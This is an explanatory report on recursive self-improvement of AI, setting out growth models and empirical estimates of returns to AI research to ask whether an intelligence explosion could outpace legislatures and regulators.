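# Recursive self-improvement of AI and whether institutions can keep pace

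## What recursive self-improvement means and what the argument claims

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the process in which AI systems help develop better AI systems, which then contribute more to developing the next ones. Mathematicians and philosophers discussed the idea for decades before any machine could take part in research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) reports that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, which was not the case a year earlier. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jack Clark of Anthropic co-wrote the paper, so this account comes partly from the companies it describes.

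People who accept that fact disagree widely about what follows from it. Some expect AI progress to speed up until years of advances arrive within months. Others expect a useful speedup that fades as the easy improvements run out. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly because they use one term for several different claims.

### Good's argument and its unstated premises

The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the classic version of the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. He added that later machines "will all be designed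 by ultra-intelligent machines", and he declined to guess what principles they would use. The philosopher David Chalmers still treated Good's argument as the basic one in *The Singularity*.

Good had been developing the idea for some years. In a 1962 essay he imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby Newton or better, then educating it, teaching it how it was built and asking it to design a larger and far more economical machine. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the idea of an intelligence explosion to a 1959 text by Good, and the broader worry to Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers".

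The argument needs three premises that Good did not spell out. One is that the machine can do the whole job of designing its successor. His definition guarantees this for intellectual work, but building an AI system today also requires running experiments on expensive chips and gathering data, which thinking cannot replace.

He also assumed that each round makes the next one easier, or at least adds more ability than the next round demands. The philosopher David Thorstad disputes this in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), arguing that the whole idea rests on implausible assumptions about growth. An Effective Altruism Forum *Summary* of his paper gives drug and agricultural research as examples of fields where spending has brought rapidly diminishing returns. The history is solid, but it does not settle the matter. Even if every idea is harder to find than the last, progress speeds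 up when the output of AI researchers grows faster than the difficulty of the next improvement, and whether it does has to be measured.

The remaining premise is that nothing else limits the rounds of improvement. Thorstad replies that a process can run no faster than its slowest part. Suppose a project takes a year, including a three-month training run that nobody can shorten. If AI did all the other work instantly, the project would still take three months. That is four times faster, but making the AI more intelligent would not speed it up any further.

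### From Yudkowsky's phrase to four separate claims

The phrase "recursive self-improvement" came into use later. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) say its origin is unclear, but that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised it and plausibly coined it. They cite his *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) and his 2008 blog post *Recursive Self-Improvement*. Yudkowsky had in mind a single program, a "seed AI", that would improve itself by rewriting its own code. In the 2008 post, he argued that when a process that can improve other processes is applied to itself, progress should either stall or accelerate sharply. He thought progress at anything like the human pace was extremely unlikely.

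Self-improvement in ordinary software commonly levels off. *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a self-optimising compiler, a program that translates a programmer's code into instructions for the chip. When it compiles its own code, it can produce a faster version of itself, but the faster version produces the same translations, so a second pass gains nothing.

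Current usage has moved far from the seed AI. The software developer Simon Willison defines RSI as ["when AI systems help train their successors"], and Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI used the initials without expanding them in a published account of its research. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reserve the term for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement, a standard a company could fall far short of for years while meeting Willison's definition.

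To get round the confusion, Cunningham and colleagues separate four claims, here in order of strength.

| Claim | Definition |
|---|---|
| Feedback loop | What a system produces today becomes an input to the same system tomorrow. AI that contributes to AI research is a case of this. |
| Automatability of research | AI can make technological improvements on its own that at least equal those of human researchers, at the same cost. |
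| Self-sustaining acceleration | AI systems suffice to speed up AI progress without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. |
| Growth to infinity in finite time | AI capabilities become infinite at a definite date. Cunningham and colleagues keep the name "intelligence explosion" for this case. |

A feedback loop can exist without AI being able to take over the research. Engineers have long used computer chips to design better chips, and the chip industry still needs engineers. AI research at Anthropic similarly still relies on people. The company reports, according to Chan and colleagues, that AI systems wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, but in August completed only 26% of its research and development work with no more than high-level human supervision. Even if AI could do all the research, people might still do some of it, because a company may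 be slow to reorganise or a regulator may require human staff.

Full automation also does not imply acceleration. Suppose a laboratory has automated all its research, and each doubling in the efficiency of its software lets it run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Suppose also that the first doubling takes 12 months. If each doubling takes three times as much research as the one before, the next two take 18 and 27 months, so progress slows even though humans do none of the research. If each doubling takes only one and a half times as much research, the next two take 9 months and just under 7, so progress accelerates. The growth equation that economists use for this generalizes the comparison between how fast research capacity grows and how fast the research needed for each doubling grows.

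In the accelerating case, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, so on paper infinitely many doublings fit into 48 months. Real systems run into physical limits first, and acceleration may end well before those. For example, if one step of a training process uses 90 units of computing and the other uses 10, and AI can improve only the larger step, improvements may come faster and faster for a while. But the total never falls below 10 units, so the gain can't exceed tenfold. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt, and they expect spurts because AI will probably help with some parts of model training much more than with others.

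The table ranks claims by strength, not by when they would happen. Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI progress would keep speeding up even if human labour and other outside inputs stopped growing. It could begin while people still do part of the work.

Chan and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" more loosely, for a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Their definition concerns how fast progress gets and does not require a mathematical infinity. If AI progress ran at ten times today's pace, a year's worth would take about five weeks, and that would qualify even if the acceleration then stopped. They regard self-sustaining acceleration as necessary for an explosion that comes from software alone, but it is not sufficient. A technology that improved by 10% in one year, 11% in the next and 12% in the year after would be accelerating,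 but slowly enough for any legislature to keep up. Proponents of the looser definition admit that it is hard to make precise, so two observers could look at the same data and disagree about whether an explosion had begun. It is still the better definition for policy questions, because a tenfold speed-up would matter a great deal whether or not progress ever became infinite. This report uses "intelligence explosion" in that sense from here on.

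### How developers build a model, and where AI can help

Whether AI can speed up AI research depends on what the research consists of. Developers of large language models start with pre-training. A neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, processes an enormous body of text and predicts each fragment from those before it. After every batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. AI systems can write and debug the code for this, make the low-level programs that run on the chips more efficient, filter the text and generate more of it. But they cannot make the training run itself instantaneous, and the longest runs currently take three months or more.

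Reinforcement learning usually comes next. The model attempts tasks with checkable results, such as a mathematics problem or a program that must pass tests. A grader scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. This method has driven much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding, and it reduces the need for examples written by humans. AI systems can help design the tasks and graders. In fields such as biology, the feedback has to come from the physical world, which makes it slower and noisier.

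Developers use most of their research computing for experiments rather than final training runs. They test ideas in smaller runs before committing to an expensive one, and throw many of the ideas away. Josh You of the research institute Epoch AI estimates that only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs and the rest to experiments, a figure Cunningham and colleagues cite. AI can propose an idea for an experiment, write the code, launch the run and analyse the result. But it still needs chips for every experiment, and a result at small scale may not hold at large scale.

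During development and before release, staff test how capable the model is and whether it behaves dangerously. AI systems can write tests and grade answers, though Chan and colleagues warn that nobody yet knows how to rely on AI to oversee other AI. The company then often gives the new model to its own researchers before the public sees it. This internal deployment closes the loop, because the model can then help build the next one. The loop's generation time is the time from one improved system to the next.

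### Software and hardware loops

The software loop consists of the improvements just described, in data, algorithms, code and working methods. It can run quickly because a company can use a better model for research almost as soon as it has one. The hardware loop works through better chips and more of them. AI already helps design chips, but manufacturing them and building data centres to house them take years. Cunningham and colleagues add a financial loop, in which more capable models earn revenue that pays for more computing. They expect its economy-wide effects to come more slowly than those of better algorithms.

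Another reason the software loop gets most of the attention is the number of AI researchers that existing chips could run. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, a token being a fragment of text about the size of a short word. In one benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researcher-days of work every day, with a range from 2 million to 200 million. The calculation assumes that systems as good as expert researchers would need no more computing to run than today's systems, and it leaves out the chips they would need for their experiments. Under those assumptions, halving the computing that each AI researcher uses would double the workforce without any new chips.

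### What is supposed to accelerate

Any claim about acceleration must specify what quantity is accelerating. In the published version of *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad makes this the first thing to specify and chooses the general intelligence of artificial agents, which is hard to measure. Researchers who work with data mostly use four other quantities.

Compute is the hardware and processing time used to train, test and run AI systems. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If developers can match last year's model with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training compute needed to match its accuracy at predicting text by a factor of 700, or a factor of roughly 2.5 per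 year.

Time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR, is the length of task that a system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled human would need. A model with a four-hour horizon at 50% will therefore fail about half of the tasks that would take a skilled human four hours, but it may complete the others in minutes. A capabilities index combines many benchmarks into one score per model. On Epoch AI's index, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and one point above its immediate predecessor, Opus 4.7.

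These quantities can accelerate separately. Efficiency could accelerate while capabilities stall, if models were nearing some ceiling. Capabilities could also accelerate only in optimising code and other work that a computer can check, while the broader abilities that matter to most of the economy lag behind. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term. Rapid improvement on a coding benchmark is therefore weak evidence of similar improvement in medicine or public administration.

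### Two questions

Whether institutions can keep pace depends on how fast AI progress could become and how fast institutions can act. Law and regulation tend to change more slowly than the technology they govern, which is known as the pacing problem. Chan and colleagues point out that legal and institutional safeguards can take years to establish. The two speeds also affect each other. For example, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026, by The Economist's count, and a shortage of compute could slow recursive self-improvement.

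A judgement on both questions takes these steps:

1. Write the feedback loop as an equation and find the condition under which progress accelerates.
2. Estimate from data whether the loop meets that condition.
3. Check whether compute, data, human tasks or sheer waiting time would hold it back.
4. Test which parts of AI research the systems can do, and measure how much they speed up researchers and whole laboratories, with an outside assessment to set against the companies' own accounts.
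5. Forecast the length of a takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it; whether that would be sudden or gradual is an old dispute.
6. Compare the forecast with the time that companies, legislatures and regulators need to respond.
7. Choose the thresholds at which companies should slow down, and the measures that governments should prepare in advance.

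## Writing the feedback loop as an equation

Economists describe research with an equation that relates the speed of progress to the amount of research effort and to how hard the remaining ideas are to find. Charles Jones introduced the usual form in 1995, for technology in general. Chan and colleagues apply it to AI software:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

A is software quality, and dA/dt is how much it improves per unit of time. E is research effort, measured as the number of researchers needed to do the same work.

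The exponent λ (lambda) describes how the speed of progress changes when more researchers work at once. Doubling E multiplies that speed by 2^λ. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If it is 0.8, they make only 1.74 times as much, because some of them duplicate each other's work or have to wait for it.

The exponent β (beta) describes how ideas get harder to find. If the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of A divides its growth rate (the percentage improvement per month) by 2^β. When β is 1, this rate halves every time the software doubles in quality.

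### Deriving the threshold

While people do the research, E depends on hiring, and the growth rate of A falls unless the workforce keeps growing. Full automation makes E depend on A. Suppose A measures inference efficiency, which is how little computing a trained model needs to do a given amount of work. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Effort is then proportional to software quality, E = kA, where k is a constant. Substituting this into the equation gives

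dA/dt = c · A^(1+λ−β), where c = k^λ

and dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of c · A^(λ−β).

Each doubling of A therefore doubles research effort, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and uses up easier ideas, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, which Chan and colleagues write as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to research effort. In the long run, r is the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of research effort. Because each doubling of quality also doubles research effort, r > 1 means that one doubling of quality leads to more than one further doubling.

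The automated laboratory in the previous section fits this equation with λ at 1. Its r was 1.71 in the case where progress accelerated and 0.63 in the case where it slowed.

### A tenfold speed-up in 17 months

For their main example, Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which make r about 1.39. Both values are averages of central estimates for three subfields of AI research. They take the first doubling to last 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how quickly software improvements alone double the efficiency of training. Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next one takes about 76% as long. The second doubling therefore lasts 3.4 months, the third 2.6, the fourth 2.0 and so on. The growth rate reaches ten times its starting value after about 8.5 doublings. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine, which take about 17 months in total.

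With λ = 0.8 and β = 1, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last. The table compares the two cases with a third, r = 1, where progress is exponential and every doubling takes the same amount of time.

| | r = 1.39 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Second doubling | 3.4 months | 4.5 months | 5.2 months |
| Ninth doubling | 0.5 months | 4.5 months | 13.6 months |
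| All nine doublings | 17 months | 40.5 months | 75 months |
| Growth rate afterwards, compared with the start | 11 times | unchanged | 0.29 times |

When r is below 1, the feedback loop does not sustain itself, but automation can still cause a burst of fast progress that policymakers would have to deal with. Suppose full automation multiplies research effort by ten on the day it arrives. With λ at 0.8, the growth rate jumps to 6.3 times its old level and then declines. If software quality had been doubling every 4.5 months, the growth rate would return to its old level in a little over two years. In that time quality would rise 10,000-fold, which would have taken five years at the old pace.

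A λ of 1.40 is odd. Economists usually take λ to be at most 1, because researchers get in each other's way, whereas 1.40 means that doubling the workforce makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Setting λ to 1 and lowering β to 0.72 leaves r unchanged, and the loop still accelerates, but the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17. So r determines whether progress accelerates, and the difference between λ and β determines how quickly.

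### Why the equation reaches infinity

The doubling times in the main example, like those of the accelerating laboratory, have a finite sum of 4.5 months divided by (1 − 0.763), or about 19 months. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, get 19.00 months from the exact equation. They also show that the result depends on what "doubling every 4.5 months" means. If it describes the growth rate at the start, rather than the length of the first doubling, the first doubling takes only 3.9 months because growth is already speeding up, and the equation reaches infinity after 16.65 months.

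The growth rate is inversely proportional to the time left. Progress is ten times as fast as at the start when a tenth of the 19 months remains, a hundred times as fast about six days before the end, and a thousand times as fast fourteen hours before the end. At that point, what used to be a year's progress takes less than nine hours, which is shorter than many single experiments.

Nobody expects this to happen. Chan and colleagues point out that some problems have to be solved in sequence and that hardware can only run so fast. Economists have also tested such equations against growth of a few per cent a year, far below the rates in the example. And the physical limits mentioned earlier must eventually push r below 1. Since the equation reaches infinity at 19 months, something it leaves out must slow growth before then. The equation could still be correct up to that point, just as exponential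 growth describes a population well until it becomes overcrowded.

An earlier forecast gives reason for caution. In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve of the same family to two thousand years of world population, and the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Li and colleagues note in October 2026, a month before that date, that the population is still finite.

Even if the equation held, the date would be hard to predict. Li and colleagues replace the equation's smooth progress with separate improvements that arrive at random, more often as the software gets better. The threshold stays at r = 1, but there is now a range of possible dates instead of one. The uncertainty shrinks only in proportion to the time left, so later forecasts are no more accurate relative to that time than earlier ones.

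They also calculate how many improvements an observer would have to see to tell acceleration from steady growth. If each improvement adds 10% and the observer accepts a 5% chance of error, their formula gives roughly 30 improvements. In the main example, those would take up about two-thirds of the time to infinity. A regulator would know much less than this observer, who sees every improvement as it happens and knows the starting rate exactly.

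### Generation time

The equation also assumes that better software speeds up research immediately, with no wait between one improved system and the next. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) shows that this wait, called the generation time, changes what kind of growth is possible.

If A starts at 1 and grows continuously under the rule dA/dt = A², with time measured in units of six months, it reaches infinity after exactly six months. If improvements instead take effect only when a new model replaces the old one every six months, A rises from 1 to 2 after six months, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and, after two and a half years, about 3.3 million. Each step multiplies A by more than the one before, so growth is faster than any exponential. But A is finite at every date, because only a finite number of steps have occurred and each added a finite amount.

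Growth can reach infinity by a fixed date only if infinitely many generations fit in before it, so generation times must shrink towards zero quickly enough. If successive generations take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total grows without limit and there is no such date. If each generation instead takes half as long as the last, starting at 1 year, the total never exceeds two years. Ord proves that growth reaches infinity by a fixed date if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and A rises above every limit, so bigger improvements per generation can't make up for generation times that shrink too slowly.

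The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a loop of the required kind in 1985. He supposed that AI did all the work of designing faster chips and ran on those chips. If the first doubling of chip speed took two years, the AI researchers would then work twice as fast and finish the next doubling in one year, then the one after that in six months. After four years, speed would be infinite. Speed reaches infinity because the generation time halves with each doubling. Real chip design needs factories as well as thought, and Ord considers it highly unlikely that any loop of AI research could bring its generation time close to zero. Li and colleagues similarly find that, in their version of the growth equation, any fixed delay prevents growth from reaching infinity.

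Growth can also be faster than exponential without having a vertical asymptote, a date at which the curve would go straight up. In a continuous equation, this happens only in a narrow range of cases, such as when dA/dt is proportional to A times its own logarithm. That could occur if A counted AI researchers and each one became slightly more productive as their number grew. Ord argues that this kind of growth becomes the default once generations take time. He sketches a likely path in which growth accelerates while automation cuts the generation time, settles into a much faster exponential when the generation time can fall no further, and levels off as the software nears its limits.

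In Ord's paper, r is the exponent 1+λ−β. In the main example, this exponent and the ratio λ/β both come to 1.39 only because β is close to 1, but the two always cross 1 together.

Ord's result removes the asymptote but leaves most of the acceleration. In the main example, if AI researchers work with one model for three months before its successor replaces it, progress starts at the same rate but takes about 27 months instead of 17 to become ten times as fast. The ten extra months would be valuable to a legislature, but they would not change what it had to prepare for. Ord agrees that even a plain tenfold speed-up would bring many of the same dangers.

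His argument is stronger against anyone who infers an asymptote from a run of data. If a capability measure grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after, it would be growing faster than exponentially, but it would stay finite however long the pattern continued. No finite set of measurements can show whether an asymptote lies ahead, because that depends on the whole future course of the loop.

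### A threshold that moves

The standard equation keeps λ and β constant, so a loop that accelerates at the start accelerates forever. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, lets the balance change along the way. He borrows the idea of a reproduction number, which in an epidemic is the number of people each patient infects. His version measures how much further improvement each small improvement in AI research ability brings about:

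R = χa/σ

Recursive gain, a, is how strongly better AI raises the productivity of later research. Operational closure, χ, is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, integration and deployment and reaches the next system. Frontier hardening, σ, is how quickly further progress gets harder. If R is above 1, small gains grow from one development cycle to the next, and if it is below 1, they shrink.

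The standard model is the special case in which capability is the logarithm of A and every gain reaches the next system. Then a is λ, σ is β, and R equals r. Burtsev's extra term shows that the main example is not far above the threshold. With an r of 1.39, a laboratory drops below it if more than 28% of the potential gain is lost because AI-written improvements fail their tests or nobody has time to integrate them.

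Delay does not change this threshold, but it limits how fast amplification can happen. A small advantage can multiply by at most R in each cycle, however much a laboratory spends on research. If R is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, the advantage grows at most 2.25-fold in a year. This is consistent with Ord's result, because being above the threshold means that gains compound but does not determine whether growth has an asymptote.

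The amplification eventually ends because progress gets harder as capability advances. Burtsev puts today's capability at 0, human-level AI at 0.5, superintelligence at 0.8 and the limit of the current research paradigm at 1, with σ rising steeply towards that limit. Without any feedback, his model takes 24 years to reach human-level AI and another 72 to reach superintelligence. In a scenario where R rises slightly above 1 and falls back before human-level AI arrives, those intervals shrink to 13 and 12 years. With a recursive gain five times as large, they shrink to four and a half years and less than six months. Even if R never exceeds 1, feedback brings superintelligence forward by 22 years.

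Burtsev took the 24 years from surveys of experts and chose the recursive gains to produce different kinds of behaviour, because nobody has measured them, so these dates are not forecasts. The useful result is that the speed of progress is not a reliable guide to amplification. A laboratory with enough money and chips can progress quickly while R is below 1, and a loop in which R has just passed 1 can look like ordinary progress for some time.

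Burtsev's model also shows why studying one company at a time can mislead. Suppose each unit of improvement at either of two laboratories leads to 0.8 units of further improvement at the same laboratory and 0.3 at the other, through published papers, shared software or staff who change jobs. Neither laboratory could sustain the loop alone, but each unit leads to 1.1 more across the two, so the gains grow with each round.

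### Choosing what A measures and how effort depends on it

The result also depends on what the modeller counts as software quality. Ideally A would combine efficiency (doing the same work with less computing) and capability (doing work that earlier systems could not do at all), but Chan and colleagues admit that nobody knows how to weigh one against the other.

Even the shape of a trend can depend on the scale used to measure it. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose strength rises roughly in a straight line when measured by Elo, the standard rating for players. Their odds of beating a fixed opponent rise exponentially over the same period, because Elo is a logarithm of those odds. He also warns that some measures could go to infinity without anything extraordinary happening. A system that stopped making mistakes on a set of tasks would have an infinite average time between failures,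 but could still be worse than people at everything else.

A modeller can measure A on any of several scales, provided that the step from A to research effort uses the same one. The 17-month example is weak on this point. The step E = kA is best justified when A measures inference efficiency, but existing estimates of r come from training efficiency, and better training efficiency gives a company a more capable model rather than more copies of the old one. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers still grows in proportion, but call this assumption potentially questionable.

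The result depends heavily on this assumption. If doubling training efficiency raised effective research effort by only 60%, the r of 1.39 would fall to about 0.94, and progress would slow. If it tripled research effort, because one brilliant researcher can do what no number of mediocre ones could, r would rise to about 2.2. The break-even point, where r equals 1, is a 65% increase in research effort.

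Modellers also have to decide what counts as research effort. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the same threshold as a sum instead of a ratio and show that it becomes harder to meet when research effort includes a fixed supply of computing power for experiments.

A more thorough remedy is to describe AI progress with more than one number. In the standard equation, enough copies of a weak researcher can replace any strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, considers this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much work it does on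 those tasks per unit of computing. Each has its own returns, and with computing and human staff fixed, progress keeps accelerating only if both returns are above 1.

Improving efficiency can't make up for a lack of progress in capability, or vice versa. If only efficiency improves, AI work becomes abundant, but the tasks left to people limit the gain, just as the step AI could not improve did in the earlier training example. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same AI workforce over more and more tasks.

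When Tadepalli applies the model to recent data, the point estimates for both returns are above 1, though efficiency is only barely above. The acceleration sustains itself in 49% of simulations. The lower of the two returns determines whether it does, and efficiency is the lower one in 80% of simulations. So if a company reports that its AI can now do many more kinds of research task, that is weak evidence of a coming explosion unless the cost of running the AI is also falling fast enough.

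## Estimating from data whether the loop would accelerate

Some researchers estimate r from past research, nearly all of it done by humans, and ask what would happen if AI took over all of the work. Others calculate whether the gains from today's mix of human and AI research are already self-sustaining. Central estimates of r are above 1, while two calculations from September 2026 put the current loop below the threshold. Both results can be right because AI still does only part of the research.

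### Estimating r from past research

When growth is steady, r equals the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. To estimate r, a researcher chooses a measure of output and a proxy for effort, such as the number of people working in the field, and compares how fast the two have grown. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year while the number of researchers doubled, r would be ln 3 / ln 2, or about 1.6.

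*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) had already compared output with research effort in several other industries. Its best-known case is computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s to 2014, but keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Chip density therefore doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, which makes r about 5.

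So ideas can get much harder to find while r stays far above 1. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarises a relevant argument by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas. They find that each unit of AI progress has taken more resources than the last, and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That makes an explosion less likely, but it does not imply that r is below 1.

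*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates r for AI itself, in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, and the 17-month example in the previous section is based on them. But in two of the three subfields the 90% interval extends below 1, so the data are also compatible with progress that fades.

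Even a precise value of r would not determine the speed of any acceleration. The speed depends on the difference between λ and β, and only their ratio can be estimated from steady growth in output and effort.

The estimates also come from a period when research effort grew far more slowly than it would after full automation. Chan and colleagues calculate that an automated workforce could grow 100-fold within months or years, while the number of American researchers took seven decades to grow that much. Nobody has observed how such rapid growth in effort affects returns.

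### Which way the estimate is likely to be wrong

Most estimates of r attribute progress to researchers alone, though it also depended on a growing supply of compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. If efficiency, researchers and experimental compute all triple every year, dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of researchers gives an r of 1. But if researchers and compute contribute equally, doubling the researchers alone adds only 41% to total effort, and the r that applies to them is 0.5. A software intelligence explosion would have to run on a roughly fixed stock of chips, so ignoring the contribution of compute overstates r. The size of the error depends on how easily extra researchers can make up for missing compute.

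Output is also hard to measure, because nobody observes algorithmic efficiency directly. Researchers take the total improvement in capability, subtract what extra training compute would have produced, and credit the rest to algorithms. This works only if a better algorithm helps small and large training runs equally. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) presents evidence against this assumption. It finds that pre-training algorithms improved about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the scale of the largest models.

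Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme case, in which algorithms are useful only up to the level that the available compute can exploit:

C = min(A, T) · T

Suppose capability (C) depends on algorithmic efficiency (A) and training compute (T), and better algorithms raise capability only if compute rises too. If A and T both start at 100, C is 10,000. If both rise to 1,000, C becomes 1,000,000, and the usual method credits algorithms with a tenfold gain. But if only A had risen, C would still be 10,000. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports a further obstacle: the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also need the most compute to discover and validate.

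Both findings suggest that the estimate of r is too high for a loop without new chips. But they may overstate the problem, because companies that expected more and more compute had little reason to look for algorithms that work especially well in small runs. With a fixed supply of compute, AI researchers might look for such algorithms and find them, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

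Measuring effort is just as difficult. A count of papers or authors in one subfield misses ideas borrowed from other subfields, and a count of one company's staff misses the university research it uses. The direction of the error depends on whether the number of people left out grew faster or slower than the number counted. Company staff numbers have probably grown faster than the wider research community, so counting only company staff overstates the growth of effort and makes r too low. Publication counts understate that growth and make r too high if companies publish less of their work as they hire more people. The choice of measure can decide the result. If efficiency triples each year, r is 1.6 when the measured workforce doubles each year and 1 when it triples.

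Some omissions make estimates of r too low. The ratio of growth rates equals r only when growth is steady, so it understates r if progress has been speeding up. Most estimates also leave out gains from post-training, which includes reinforcement learning.

They leave out inference efficiency too, although Cunningham and colleagues show that the extra loop it creates can push the system over the threshold when better training alone would not. For now that loop looks weak. METR had AI agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that developers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents' result comes from a single run, so it is only a rough guide.

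Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* extends this doubt to large numbers of AI researchers. The 17-month example assumes increasing returns to extra researchers, but in the experiments Naam reviews, each doubling of the number of agents usually improves their ability to solve hard problems by the same amount as the previous doubling, or by less. If research worked like that, r would eventually fall below 1 however high it started. But a research programme also contains many separate questions, and Naam accepts that the amount of independent work completed can grow in proportion to the number of agents. His evidence is therefore strongest for progress that depends on a few difficult breakthroughs.

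### How fast algorithms are improving

Estimating r requires a figure for the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, and published figures range from 1.5-fold to tenfold. Cunningham and colleagues list three besides the two from Gundlach and colleagues. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) puts the gain in pre-training at threefold, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) puts the gain across all of training at 3.5-fold, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives the tenfold figure.

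The last column of the table divides each growth rate by the growth rate of research effort, assuming that effort, including experimental compute, triples every year.

| Estimate | Yearly gain | Time to double | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training at small scale (Gundlach and colleagues) | 1.5-fold | 21 months | 0.4 |
| Pre-training at the largest scale (Gundlach and colleagues) | 2.5-fold | 9 months | 0.8 |
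| Pre-training (Ho and colleagues) | 3-fold | 7.6 months | 1.0 |
| All of training (Whitfill and colleagues) | 3.5-fold | 6.6 months | 1.1 |
| All of training (Epoch AI) | 10-fold | 3.6 months | 2.1 |

The doubling time of 4.5 months in the 17-month example equals 6.3-fold a year, which is towards the upper end.

The estimates disagree partly because they cover different things. An estimate for pre-training leaves out changes in post-training, which can make the same model much better at mathematics. The estimates also depend on the scale of the model, for the reasons above. And since 2024 companies have published little about how much compute they use to train their models, so anyone estimating recent gains has to guess how much of the improvement came from compute.

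Improvements in data make the higher figures harder to interpret. Beren Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress Is Data Progress* that much of the apparent gain comes from better filtering of text and from expensive post-training material. If so, some of the tenfold gain came from data that companies bought rather than from their researchers' discoveries. AI could perhaps produce post-training material itself by designing new reinforcement learning tasks, but filtering a body of text looks more like a one-time improvement.

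### Whether today's loop already sustains itself

The calculation by Cunningham and colleagues starts from the loop as it is now. They multiply three quantities:

- the return to research, which is r for all research inputs together;
- the proportional rise in research effort when AI becomes more capable;
- the rise in capability when algorithms become more efficient.

If the product is above 1, the acceleration sustains itself. Under full automation, with every doubling of efficiency also doubling research effort, the last two factors would multiply to 1, and the test would be whether r is above 1.

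They set r at 1, on the grounds that efficiency, staff and compute have all roughly tripled each year. For capability they use Epoch AI's index, on which a model trained with three times as much compute scores about 7 points higher, and they assume that a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency does the same. The loop then sustains itself only if those 7 points triple the company's research effort. In their formula, each point has to increase research effort at a continuously compounded rate of about 15%, which is equivalent to about 17% from one point to the next.

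Nobody has measured how much each point adds to engineers' productivity, so they make a rough estimate from the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. When the older model appeared, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In a later survey at Anthropic, engineers estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded, which gives the loop a little over half the strength it needs to accelerate.

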